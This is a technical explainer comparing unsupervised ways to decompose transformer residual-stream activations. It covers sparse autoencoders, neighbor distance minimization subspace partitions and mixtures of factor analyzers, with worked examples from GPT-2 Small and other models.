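# Unsupervised Subspaces and Sparse Autoencoder Features in the Residual Stream

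## Activations, features and two ways of dividing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. At every layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers have to divide this vector into parts before they can ask what each part represents. Two ways of dividing it need no human labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary. A partition splits the space of possible vectors into a modest number of mutually orthogonal subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin) and takes the vector's component in each. Researchers have studied SAEs far more, and they do not yet know whether subspaces are as easy to interpret as SAE features, matter as much to the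 model's output, or cover as much of what the model represents.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers and keep one running vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h, with d entries. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, d is 768.

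There is no reason to expect an individual entry of h to mean anything by itself. If we rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same way. Researchers therefore have to search for the directions or subspaces that are meaningful.

Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to look at subspaces. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to separate subspaces without altering each other's information. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how layers communicate in two language models, supports this idea. It finds that layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces from which later layers read, and that one such subspace in GPT-2 has just three dimensions. However, at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier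 layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons can write only to the stream, so some sharing of space looks unavoidable.

### Features as directions, and superposition

A feature, in the broad sense, is a property of the input that the model represents, in whatever geometric form. A more precise definition is hard to give. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers "any function of the input", which is too permissive because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car. It also considers "any concept a human understands", which is too narrow because a model may use concepts that people lack. The paper tentatively defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

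Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in activation space. If features with directions w₁, w₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen". The network's architecture also supports the assumption, because a layer applies a linear map and then a nonlinearity. A neuron can therefore pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature in a curved or tangled form would take several layers to extract.

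At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. Superposition uses these almost orthogonal directions to store more features than dimensions. The features then interfere, because each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of many others. When features are rare, few are active together, so there is little interference. *Toy Models* demonstrates this trade-off in a tiny network that must represent five features in two dimensions. When features are nearly always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

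Large models may do the same, but this is less certain than the idea's popularity might suggest. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, still lists superposition as a core hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders: a dictionary of directions

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a great many, the obvious thing to do is to learn the list of directions. Barez and colleagues trace this approach back to decades of work on sparse coding, which predates language models. An SAE approximates an activation as

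$$h \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where b is a fixed bias vector, each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a decoder direction in the d-dimensional space, and each $a_j$ is a number that depends on h. One direction together with its activation value makes up one SAE latent. The number of latents m is far larger than d, but on any given token nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. An encoder computes them: it takes a weighted sum of the entries of h for each latent, adds a bias, and in the standard version sets negative results to zero.

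That last step alone does not make the code sparse. One remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activation values to the reconstruction error during training. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out the effect when the dictionary directions are orthogonal and the error term is half the squared distance. Each coefficient shrinks by λ, and any coefficient smaller than λ becomes exactly zero. Real dictionaries are not orthogonal, so the arithmetic is more complicated, but the penalty still pushes coefficients towards zero and leaves the surviving ones too small. Training could also lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by making the activation values tiny and the decoder directions long, which is why Dalili and Mahdavi fix the length of every direction at one.

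The main alternative is a top-k rule. The SAEs in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keep the k largest latents on each token, set the rest to zero, and need no penalty. The drawback is that k is the same for every token, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term.

Dictionaries can get very large. One in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) has 32,768 latents for a 512-dimensional stream, or 64 per dimension. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the company Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. (The nominal sizes flatter the larger dictionaries: about 65% of the latents in the largest one never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.)

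A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the latents match the model's own features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. SAEs are built on the assumption that each latent has one direction, which fits poorly with features that need two or more dimensions together.

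### Partitions: a division into subspaces

A partition starts from an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and perhaps reflects) the activation. One then cuts the rotated list of d numbers into S consecutive blocks, with $d_1$ numbers in the first, $d_2$ in the second, and so on. Each block corresponds to a subspace of the original space. If $P_s$ is the projection onto subspace s, then

$$h = \sum_{s=1}^{S} P_s h, \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s = d.$$

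This decomposition is exact, while the SAE's is approximate, and it is not sparse, because every activation has a component in every subspace. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, learn both R and the block sizes from activations alone, using neighbor distance minimization (NDM). At one layer of GPT-2 Small, NDM produces thirteen subspaces: one with 128 dimensions, two with 96, four with 64 and six with 32, for a total of 768.

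A random rotation with arbitrary block sizes also satisfies both equations, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that the blocks mean anything. Whether the blocks are meaningful depends on the choice of R and the block sizes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to choose R. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on until it has d directions. One can leave these as lines or group them into larger blocks. As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent language network through a sentence. But variance is a poor guide to meaning, because a direction can vary a lot and carry several unrelated things. PCA also has no rule for where one block should end and the next begin.

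Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, also learns a rotation, and there is much better reason to think the subspaces it finds are meaningful, but it needs supervision. The researcher first writes down a small causal model of how the network might solve a task, with named variables, and the method then searches for a subspace that plays the role of a given variable. It can therefore only find variables that somebody has thought of in advance. Huang and Hahn learn a rotation without specifying a causal model first.

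### One example: the previous token

GPT-2 Small should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". By the fifth layer, the residual stream at "went" encodes that the previous token was "John". Swapping the first two names changes the encoded previous token to "Mary".

An SAE may have one latent for "previous token is John", another for "previous token is Mary", and in principle one for every other token in the vocabulary. The dictionary doesn't indicate that these latents belong together or that only one of them can apply at a time. Partitioning aims to find a single subspace for "previous token", in which John and Mary are different points or directions. In programming terms, the subspace is a variable and each SAE latent is one of its possible values. Superposition remains, because a 64-dimensional subspace cannot represent thousands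 of tokens in mutually orthogonal directions, but the overlap stays within that subspace.

### Independence

"Previous token" and "position in the text" make sensible separate variables because knowing one gives very little information about the other. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The mutual information of X and Y is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is entropy, the uncertainty of a variable in bits.

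A small example shows how this criterion differs from PCA's. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and is equally likely to be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1). The coordinates have zero correlation, but they are dependent, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. Each coordinate has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate takes one of two values and all four combinations are equally likely. The mutual information is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the new coordinates are independent. PCA cannot identify these axes because the variance is the same in every direction.

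No rotation makes the two coordinates of seven equally spaced points on a circle independent, so the plane has to be kept as one subspace. The days of the week are an example, and Dalili and Mahdavi plot a ring for them in the model Mistral-7B. For more than two subspaces, total correlation measures the dependence among them. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and Huang and Hahn interpret NDM as a heuristic for reducing it.

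### Patching

Independence is a statistical property of the activations, and a subspace could have it and still make no difference to what the model does. To find out, researchers intervene. Subspace patching takes three runs of the model. The first processes the clean sentence as usual. The second processes an altered sentence, and the researcher saves its activation at the same layer and position. The third processes the clean sentence again, but with one component swapped:

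$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{clean}} - P_s h_{\text{clean}} + P_s h_{\text{altered}}.$$

The model finishes its computation from there, and the patching effect is the difference between the first output and the third. In the example, Huang and Hahn patch the tokens that follow the two names in the opening clause. If subspace s holds the previous token, later attention heads should treat the wrong name as the repeated one, and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" should fall. If s holds something else, that preference should change little.

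The same operation works poorly on single SAE latents. If one only switches on the "Mary" latent at "went", the activation encodes both names as the previous token, and if one only switches off the "John" latent, it encodes no previous token. A clean swap needs both changes together, but the SAE does not show which latents exclude each other. Patching the "John" latent also has no real effect on sentences without a John, and testing tens of thousands of latents one by one takes a lot of computing time. Huang and Hahn give these as reasons for leaving single latents out of their patching tests. They have a stake in the matter, but an average patching effect over many sentences does suit a variable much better than a value.

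Patching can also mislead by activating a dormant pathway, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described. For example, one direction may vary between inputs but have no effect on the output, while another would affect the output but never varies in practice. A patch along the diagonal between them pushes the activation into the second direction and changes the output, although the model never uses this pathway on normal text. Huang and Hahn reply that dividing the space along this diagonal leaves two highly dependent subspaces, which their method avoids. That seems right if the learned subspaces are close to independent, but in dozens of dimensions their independence can only be estimated.

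### What "comparable" can mean

The claim that subspaces and SAE latents are comparable may mean that both methods recover the same geometric objects. The latents for John, Mary and every other previous token would then have decoder directions that lie in one subspace of the partition and together span it. Because a single direction cannot equal a 64-dimensional subspace, a subspace has to be matched with a group of latents, and that group has to be found first.

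Even if subspaces and SAE latents differ geometrically, one could still claim that they are equally interpretable and equally useful for causal work, meaning that a person can say what a unit encodes and that changing it alters the output as this interpretation predicts. Huang and Hahn judge a single SAE latent to be about as interpretable as a single preimage, the set of inputs that give nearly the same activation in a subspace, but they did not measure this. Their comparison is also between a latent and one *value* of a subspace. The subspace as a whole must also encode the same type of information across inputs, a requirement that doesn't apply to a single latent. However, interpreting thirteen subspaces gives an account of the layer, whereas thirteen latents cover very little of it.

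A partition accounts for all of h by construction, whereas the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But at the GPT-2 layer they examined most thoroughly, Huang and Hahn could not interpret two of the eleven subspaces, which together make up 64 of the 768 dimensions. An SAE can also lack a latent for a concept that the model represents, and Templeton and colleagues say that their set is incomplete. Neither the share of variance explained nor the share of dimensions interpreted shows how many concepts are missing.

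## How subspaces are found without labels

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) learns the rotation and block sizes of a partition together. Huang and Hahn derive it from a claim about which features can safely share dimensions. The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), an older statistical model recently applied to language models, also finds subspaces, but it divides the activations rather than the dimensions.

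### Features that exclude each other

Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion between features may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than rarity, the usual explanation. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why. If one feature is active, the activation lies along that feature's direction, and a later layer can recover it with only weak interference from the others. If two features 144 degrees apart are both active with strength 1, their sum has a length of only 0.62 and points exactly along the feature between them. A later layer would then detect a feature that is absent and get a faint signal (0.19) from each of the two that are present.

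Features that share dimensions interfere when they are active together, which happens less often when the features are rare. Two features that can never be active together don't interfere, however common each one is, so a model loses little by packing them into the same few dimensions. Features that often occur together need directions closer to right angles.

Huang and Hahn think that mutual exclusion is pervasive in language. If the previous token is "the", it is not any other token, and if two digits add up to 5, they do not also add up to 6. (Another of their examples, that the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob, fails for "Alice and Bob left".) They call a set of features a feature group if at most one of them is active at a time. Features in different groups vary independently. In the ideal case, each group has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, and the features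 within a group are in superposition. An activation is then the sum of at most one feature from each group.

### The nearest-neighbour objective

If a group of features has its own subspace, the activations' components in that subspace lie along a few lines, one per feature, because no activation combines two features of the group. Each activation is then likely to have a close neighbour there. In a subspace that mixes parts of two groups, the components include many combinations of features, so they spread out and their nearest neighbours are further away. Short nearest-neighbour distances are therefore a sign of a good partition, and measuring them doesn't require knowing what any of the features are.

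NDM takes N activations, multiplies each by an orthogonal matrix R, and cuts the result into S blocks. Write $\hat{h}_n^{(s)}$ for block s of activation n. For every activation and every block, the algorithm searches for the other activation whose block s is closest. This neighbour can differ from block to block. In "When Mary and John went to the store", the activation at "went" might be closest in one block to another token that follows "John", and in another block to the fifth token of an unrelated text. If n*(s) is the neighbour of activation n in block s, the objective is

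$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert \hat{h}_n^{(s)}-\hat{h}_{n^*(s)}^{(s)}\right\rVert \quad \text{subject to } R^{\top}R = I.$$

The constraint keeps R orthogonal, because otherwise R could make every distance zero by shrinking all the activations to a single point. Rotating the axes within a block doesn't change the distances, so NDM determines the subspaces but not specific directions within them.

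Six points in three dimensions are enough to see the objective at work. Each point is the sum of one of three unit vectors in the xy plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a z value of +1 or −1. The three vectors form one feature group and the two z values form the other, so the right partition is the xy plane and the z axis. For each way of cutting up the space, one can work out the mean nearest-neighbour distance in every block and add up the results:

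| Blocks | Mean nearest-neighbour distance, summed over blocks |
|---|---|
| xy and z | 0 |
| xz and y | 0.5 |
| yz and x | 0.87 |
| x, y and z separately | 0 |

When the space is split into xy and z, each point has the same xy coordinates as the point with the opposite z value, and the same z value as two other points. In each subspace, the distance between a point and its matches is therefore zero.

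With the split into xz and y, every point still coincides with another on the y axis, but only four of the six do in the xz plane. These four are built from the vectors at 120 and 240 degrees, which have the same x value, −0.5, so they coincide in pairs. The other two points have an x value of 1, and each is 1.5 away from its nearest neighbour. The mean nearest-neighbour distance over the six points is therefore (1.5 + 1.5)/6, or 0.5. The split into yz and x is even worse, because every point in the yz plane is 0.87 away from its nearest neighbour.

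Real features vary in strength, so two activations are unlikely to match exactly, and in a block with dozens of dimensions a small sample may contain nothing close to a given activation. The number of activations searched therefore matters. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn's best setting compares each activation with 409,600 others (25 × 2¹⁴).

In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of 128 activations and finds the nearest neighbour of each one in each block. It then holds those neighbours fixed and adjusts R slightly to bring the pairs closer together. The adjustment may change which activations are nearest, so the next step needs a new search. With 24 blocks, each step involves about 1.3 billion distances. The gradient also depends only on the current pairs, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the best R. In small synthetic models, Huang and Hahn sometimes found R stuck with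 two feature groups in one block. They could often fix this by mixing a pair of blocks with a random rotation, but this did not help in preliminary runs on language models.

### Choosing the block sizes

In the last row of the table, splitting the xy plane into two separate lines also gives a total of 0, although x and y belong to the same feature group. The objective is therefore useful for choosing a rotation when the block sizes are given, but it is not reliable for choosing the sizes.

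NDM starts with many small blocks and merges those that are dependent. It estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the sum of their dimensions. If the result is above a threshold, the pair is a candidate for merging. In the six-point example, suppose the starting blocks are the three axes. The mutual information between x and y is 0.92 bits, or 0.46 after dividing by two dimensions, while z shares no information with either. Any threshold between 0 and 0.46 therefore merges x and y and correctly keeps z separate.

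The division is needed because larger blocks contain more information and so can share more. The aim is to measure the fraction of a pair's entropy that disappears once one of the two blocks is known, and Huang and Hahn use the number of dimensions as a "very rough estimate" of entropy. Two 32-dimensional blocks can differ greatly in how much they encode. The mutual information is also an estimate, from a standard technique that, again, relies on distances between neighbours. Before applying this technique, the algorithm rescales each block to the same total variance, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged but reduces the error of the estimate.

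For GPT-2 Small, R starts as the identity matrix, and the 768 dimensions start as 24 blocks of 32, each half the width of an attention head. R trains for 20,000 steps without merging. After that, the algorithm measures the mutual information between blocks every 8,000 steps and merges pairs above a threshold of 0.04, starting with the most dependent. Each block can merge only once per round, and the number of mergers per round is at most one eighth of the number of blocks, so the first round has at most three. A merger does not change R, except that it may reorder the rows, but the search for neighbours then uses the combined block. Training stops when no pair is above the threshold.

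Huang and Hahn applied this to the residual stream after the fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth layers, and found 11, 11, 12 and 13 subspaces, respectively. Of the 11 subspaces after the fifth layer, two have 128 dimensions, two have 96, three have 64 and four have 32. At all four layers, the estimated mutual information between subspaces is much lower than between blocks of the same sizes taken from the unrotated stream.

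These counts depend on the threshold. With the same search size and the same interval between rounds, the results were:

| Threshold | Subspaces at the four layers | Average concentration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 11, 11, 12, 13 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 12, 15, 14, 15 | 0.71 |

The score comes from patching tests on known circuits in GPT-2 Small. It is high when changing one piece of information in the input acts mainly through one subspace. A threshold of 0.05 scored practically as well as 0.04 and produced up to four more subspaces per layer, so there is no reason to treat a particular count, such as thirteen after the tenth layer, as the true number of variables.

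The table also shows that NDM involves some supervision. Training R uses no labels, but Huang and Hahn chose the settings by their scores on these tests, which rely on other researchers' earlier findings about the model. They tried three search sizes, two merging intervals and four thresholds, 24 combinations in all, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. That gap is large enough to matter, and anyone applying NDM to a model without known circuits will have no such score to use. Some lessons from GPT-2 may still carry over, since a larger search and a longer interval between mergers usually helped. The threshold is harder to carry over. Huang and Hahn settled on 0.02 for Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba and 0.01 for Gemma-2-2B from Google, both larger models, with starting blocks of 64 and 72 dimensions.

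The text used to collect activations also affected the results. MiniPile, a small collection, gave better scores than OpenWebText in all six settings that Huang and Hahn compared, although OpenWebText is much closer to GPT-2's training data. They suspect the reason is that MiniPile is more diverse.

In GPT-2, the algorithm starts with 32-dimensional blocks and merges them but never splits them, so it cannot find a subspace smaller than 32 dimensions. A variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, might need only two or three dimensions, and would then share a block with something else. Huang and Hahn expect that models have such small subspaces, and leave a finer partition to future work.

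Training one partition at one point in GPT-2's residual stream takes about 2 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, so training one for each of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers would take about a day, not counting the search for good settings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, one partition takes about 8 hours.

### Older relatives and failed alternatives

Statisticians and signal-processing researchers have long studied a very similar problem. Independent component analysis assumes that recorded signals are a linear mixture of independent one-dimensional sources, and tries to undo the mixing. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, allowed a source to have several components that may depend on each other but must be independent of other sources. In electrical recordings from a pregnant woman, for example, the mother's heartbeat can take up two dimensions and the foetus's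 one. Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied this idea to natural images in 2000, and found subspaces in which the length of an image's projection stays nearly the same when a pattern shifts slightly. The approach became known as independent subspace analysis. Some later algorithms estimate entropy from nearest-neighbour distances, and Huang and Hahn use such an estimate in their heuristic justification of NDM as a way to make subspaces independent.

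Independent subspace analysis, however, allows any invertible mixture. It usually begins by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. An orthogonal matrix can then separate the sources, even if their subspaces were not orthogonal in the original data. NDM learns R on unwhitened activations, so its subspaces have to be orthogonal in the residual stream itself, and directions with a large variance contribute larger distances to the objective.

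Huang and Hahn tried several other ways of finding a partition. One top-down method divides the whole space into two subspaces, trying three different sizes for the pair, keeps the division with the lowest mutual information, and then repeats this on each part. Its advantage is that it produces a tree, in which a large subspace for the current token, for instance, could branch into the token itself and knowledge about it. In preliminary experiments, it was slower than merging and gave no better results.

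Two other attempts replaced distances with an adversary. In the first, a neural network is trained to classify whether two blocks come from the same activation or from different ones, while R is trained to make this harder. The mutual information between the blocks did not fall significantly. In the second, two networks are trained to predict each block from the other, while R is trained to make their predictions worse. This did better, but it left much higher mutual information than the top-down version of NDM and was harder to train. Huang and Hahn tentatively attribute these results to optimisation difficulties and do not rule out either idea. Smaller changes to NDM, such as using the angle between activations or the logarithm of the distance, did not improve it either.

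### Mixtures of factor analyzers

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) observe that activations form clusters of related meaning, and that a few dimensions are enough to describe the variation within each cluster. Their model therefore covers the space with many regions, each with its own centre and low-dimensional subspace.

The building block is factor analysis, an old statistical technique that explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. For region k, the model is

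$$h = \mu_k + W_k f + \varepsilon.$$

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, and f is a short list of hidden factors, which the model treats as independent normal variables with variance 1. The columns of Wₖ are the loadings. Each is a direction in activation space, and shows how the activation changes when one factor changes. The last term, ε, is noise, with a separate variance for every coordinate but no correlation between coordinates. (This fits a residual stream a little awkwardly, because its individual coordinates need not mean anything.)

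A mixture of K such regions assigns every possible activation the probability density

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(h \mid \mu_k,\ W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi\right).$$

The weight πₖ is the expected share of activations from region k, $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density with the given mean and covariance, and Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, which all regions share. Using loadings reduces the number of parameters. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so an unrestricted covariance matrix would need about 8.4 million numbers for each region, while ten loadings need 40,960.

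As in NDM, the individual axes of a subspace are arbitrary, because rotating the ten factors and adjusting the loadings to match leaves the density unchanged. The meaningful unit is therefore the region's centre together with the subspace its loadings span.

Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described a way to fit such mixtures in 1996. Shafran and colleagues use gradient descent instead. They first run K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on 4 million activations and take the cluster centres as the initial μₖ. All regions start with equal weight and random loadings. Training then adjusts the centres, loadings, weights and noise variances together to make the observed activations as probable as possible under the model. The boundaries between regions therefore change along with the subspaces inside them, whereas clustering first and then running PCA on each cluster would leave the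 clusters fixed.

The choice of initial centres affects both training time and the fitted model. Training converged in 28,008 steps when K-means set the initial centres, and in 38,880 when they were drawn at random from a normal distribution, which also left the final centres closer together. Starting from randomly chosen activations took 26,136 steps, slightly fewer than with K-means, and removes the need to run K-means, but the data had a lower probability under the fitted model.

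Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, and each region had ten loadings. Using ten for every region is a compromise between capturing the main variation and limiting the compute needed for training. Some regions presumably need more dimensions and others fewer.

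### From an activation to a region and an offset

Once the model is fitted, one can ask which region an activation belongs to. Bayes' rule gives the probability of region k for activation h, which statisticians call its responsibility:

$$r_k(h) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_j, C_j)}, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi.$$

A region can have a high responsibility even if its centre is not the closest, provided that the difference between activation and centre lies along its loadings. The next step is to estimate the factors inside the region:

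$$\hat{f}_k = \left(I + W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}W_k\right)^{-1} W_k^{\top}\Psi^{-1}(h-\mu_k).$$

The estimate f̂ₖ comes from projecting the difference between the activation and the region's centre μₖ onto the region's subspace, with less weight on noisy coordinates and a slight pull towards zero. The full reconstruction is the sum of μₖ + Wₖf̂ₖ over all regions, weighted by responsibility. If one region has nearly all the responsibility, the reconstruction is approximately that region's centre plus an offset within its subspace.

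Suppose a mixture models the six points from the NDM example with three regions, centred on the three unit vectors at z = 0. Each region has a single loading along the z axis, and the noise variance is 0.01 in every coordinate. The point (1, 0, 1) belongs to the region centred on (1, 0, 0) with near certainty. Its estimated factor is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the reconstruction is (1, 0, 0) plus an offset of (0, 0, 0.99). The estimate is pulled slightly towards zero because the model treats a small part of each point's offset from its centre as noise.

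Two regions could describe the same six points, with centres at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) and two loadings each that span the xy plane. The z value would then determine the region, and the vector in the plane would be the offset. The number of regions and loadings the researcher allows can therefore affect whether the choice of region or the offset represents a property of the text. In language models, the region can correspond to a word and the offset to how the word is used. For example, Shafran and colleagues found a region in Llama-3.1-8B that centres on the token "National", with offsets that vary between contexts such as sports leagues and government bodies.

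### Dividing the dimensions or dividing the data

NDM divides the dimensions once for all inputs, while MFA divides the data into regions and gives each region its own subspace. In the three-region version of the six-point example, MFA has a separate z axis in each region, and nothing in the model records that the three loadings represent the same property. NDM finds one z axis that all six points share.

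With NDM, a researcher can patch a subspace between any two activations, because both are divided into the same subspaces. MFA offsets don't share a division in this way, because each region has its own factors. For example, the third factor in the region for "National" has no counterpart in a region about films, so moving it there would have no clear meaning.

Clustering also works poorly when properties combine freely. Suppose that 50 topics can each occur with 50 grammatical roles, and that both properties move the activation too far for a ten-dimensional offset to cover. A mixture would need up to 2,500 regions to represent the combinations, while a partition could represent them with two subspaces. However, NDM has to reserve dimensions permanently for each subspace, even if its contents matter only in rare contexts. A mixture can describe variation found only among uses of one word,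 for example, without including it in the description of other text. It can also have far more subspaces. With 8,000 regions and ten loadings each, the subspaces have 80,000 dimensions in total, which is possible only because they overlap and need not be orthogonal.

Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), MFA has a dictionary of vectors, most of which have a weight close to zero for any given activation. The dictionary consists of its centres and loadings, about 88,000 vectors in total. But an SAE can combine any of its latents, whereas in MFA a centre and its ten loadings are used together, and the responsibilities of all the regions must add up to 1. Because of this last requirement, as Shafran and colleagues point out, the model may assign an activation that falls outside every region in the training data to the nearest one, which gives a poor reconstruction. An NDM partition still reconstructs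 such an activation exactly, but its subspaces may no longer encode what they encoded on familiar text.

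## What each method assumes about geometry

SAEs, NDM and MFA produce units whether or not a model's features have the geometry the method assumes. For example, an SAE trained on activations that contain a circular feature still produces a list of single directions, so readers need to know each method's assumptions to judge its units.

A fourth method belongs in the comparison. A block-sparse dictionary resembles an SAE, but its units are small subspaces, and each one switches on or off as a whole. Dalili and Mahdavi, who train such a dictionary, model an activation as

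$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{F} V_i z_i + \xi.$$

The columns of $V_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of feature i, $z_i$ lists the feature's coordinates in that subspace, and ξ is noise. At most s of the F features are active at once. The subspaces are orthogonal or nearly so, since the cosine between directions in two different subspaces is at most μ, which is small.

| Method | What a feature is | How the units relate | Active on one token | A case that fits badly |
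|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One direction with a strength | Nearly orthogonal, and can outnumber the dimensions | A few latents | A property that varies around a circle |
| NDM | One direction in a subspace shared with features that exclude it | Orthogonal, statistically independent subspaces | Every subspace, with at most one feature in each | Properties that often predict each other |
| MFA | A region's centre, or an offset within the region | Regions can overlap and have subspaces at any angle | Usually one region | Many properties that combine freely |
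| Block-sparse dictionary | A small subspace with several coordinates | Nearly orthogonal, and their dimensions can add up to more than d | A few subspaces | Subspaces that overlap strongly |

The block-sparse model is the same as the SAE's model when each subspace has one dimension. It is a partition when μ = 0, the subspaces together fill the whole space, and all of them are active. MFA's regions are flat, so it takes several of them to cover a curved surface.

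Dalili and Mahdavi have some evidence on local flatness from GPT-2 Small. They divided 120,000 activations into 256 clusters, fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each cluster, and reconstructed each of 30,000 new activations from up to 16 of these subspaces. This captured 84.0% of the variance, against 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional PCA subspace. Both methods can use 256 dimensions per activation, but the clustered method can choose from up to 4,096, so it should have some advantage. Their model also adds local subspaces together, which MFA hardly does.

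### From entropy to distance

Real features may not fall neatly into groups that exclude each other, so Huang and Hahn also justify NDM in a way that doesn't depend on such groups. They argue that NDM reduces the total correlation of the subspace components $X_1, \dots, X_S$, which is

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \dots, X_S).$$

Multiplying a continuous vector by a matrix R changes its entropy by log |det R|. An orthogonal matrix has a determinant of 1 or −1, so the change is zero and the last term is the same for every rotation. A rotation that lowers the sum of the subspace entropies therefore lowers total correlation by the same amount. In the earlier example of four points in a plane, the rotation lowered the separate entropies but left the joint entropy unchanged.

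So far the argument is exact. To get from entropy to distance, Huang and Hahn use an estimate that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987. Where activations crowd together, nearest neighbours are close and entropy is low. In its usual form, the estimate for a block with $d_s$ dimensions is

$$\hat{H}(X_s) = \frac{d_s}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \epsilon_n^{(s)} + \text{const},$$

where $\epsilon_n^{(s)}$ is twice the distance from activation n to its nearest neighbour in the block. NDM minimises the plain distances instead, with no logarithm and no factor $d_s$. (Huang and Hahn leave $d_s$ out of the estimate too, which makes no difference while all blocks have the same size, but does once some have merged.) They call the connection heuristic, and it is worth checking how much it loses.

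Within a single block, it loses little. If the activations fill the block with a smooth density and N is large, the mean distance is approximately

$$\bar{\epsilon}^{(s)} \approx c\, N^{-1/d_s}\, e^{H'(X_s)/d_s},$$

where c depends only on $d_s$. H′ is the Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/$d_s$, a relative of ordinary entropy that gets closer to it as the order approaches 1. In 32 dimensions the order is 0.97, so a shorter mean distance does indicate lower entropy of nearly the usual kind.

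The problem comes from adding distances across blocks. Suppose two 32-dimensional blocks have typical neighbour distances of 10 and 0.1, and a change in R turns these into 9 and 0.5. The sum of the distances falls from 10.1 to 9.5, so NDM accepts the change. But their product rises from 1 to 4.5, which increases the estimated entropy by about 69 bits (32 × log₂ 4.5). NDM can therefore accept a small improvement in a block with large distances even when the change makes the blocks much more dependent overall.

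The two objectives can also agree. For normally distributed data in two dimensions, with one axis per block, both choose the PCA axes. Neighbour distances are then proportional to the standard deviations along the axes. If the variances are 4 and 1, the standard deviations sum to 3 on the PCA axes and 3.16 after a 45-degree rotation. More generally, the discrepancy is small if the blocks have similar distances relative to their dimensions.

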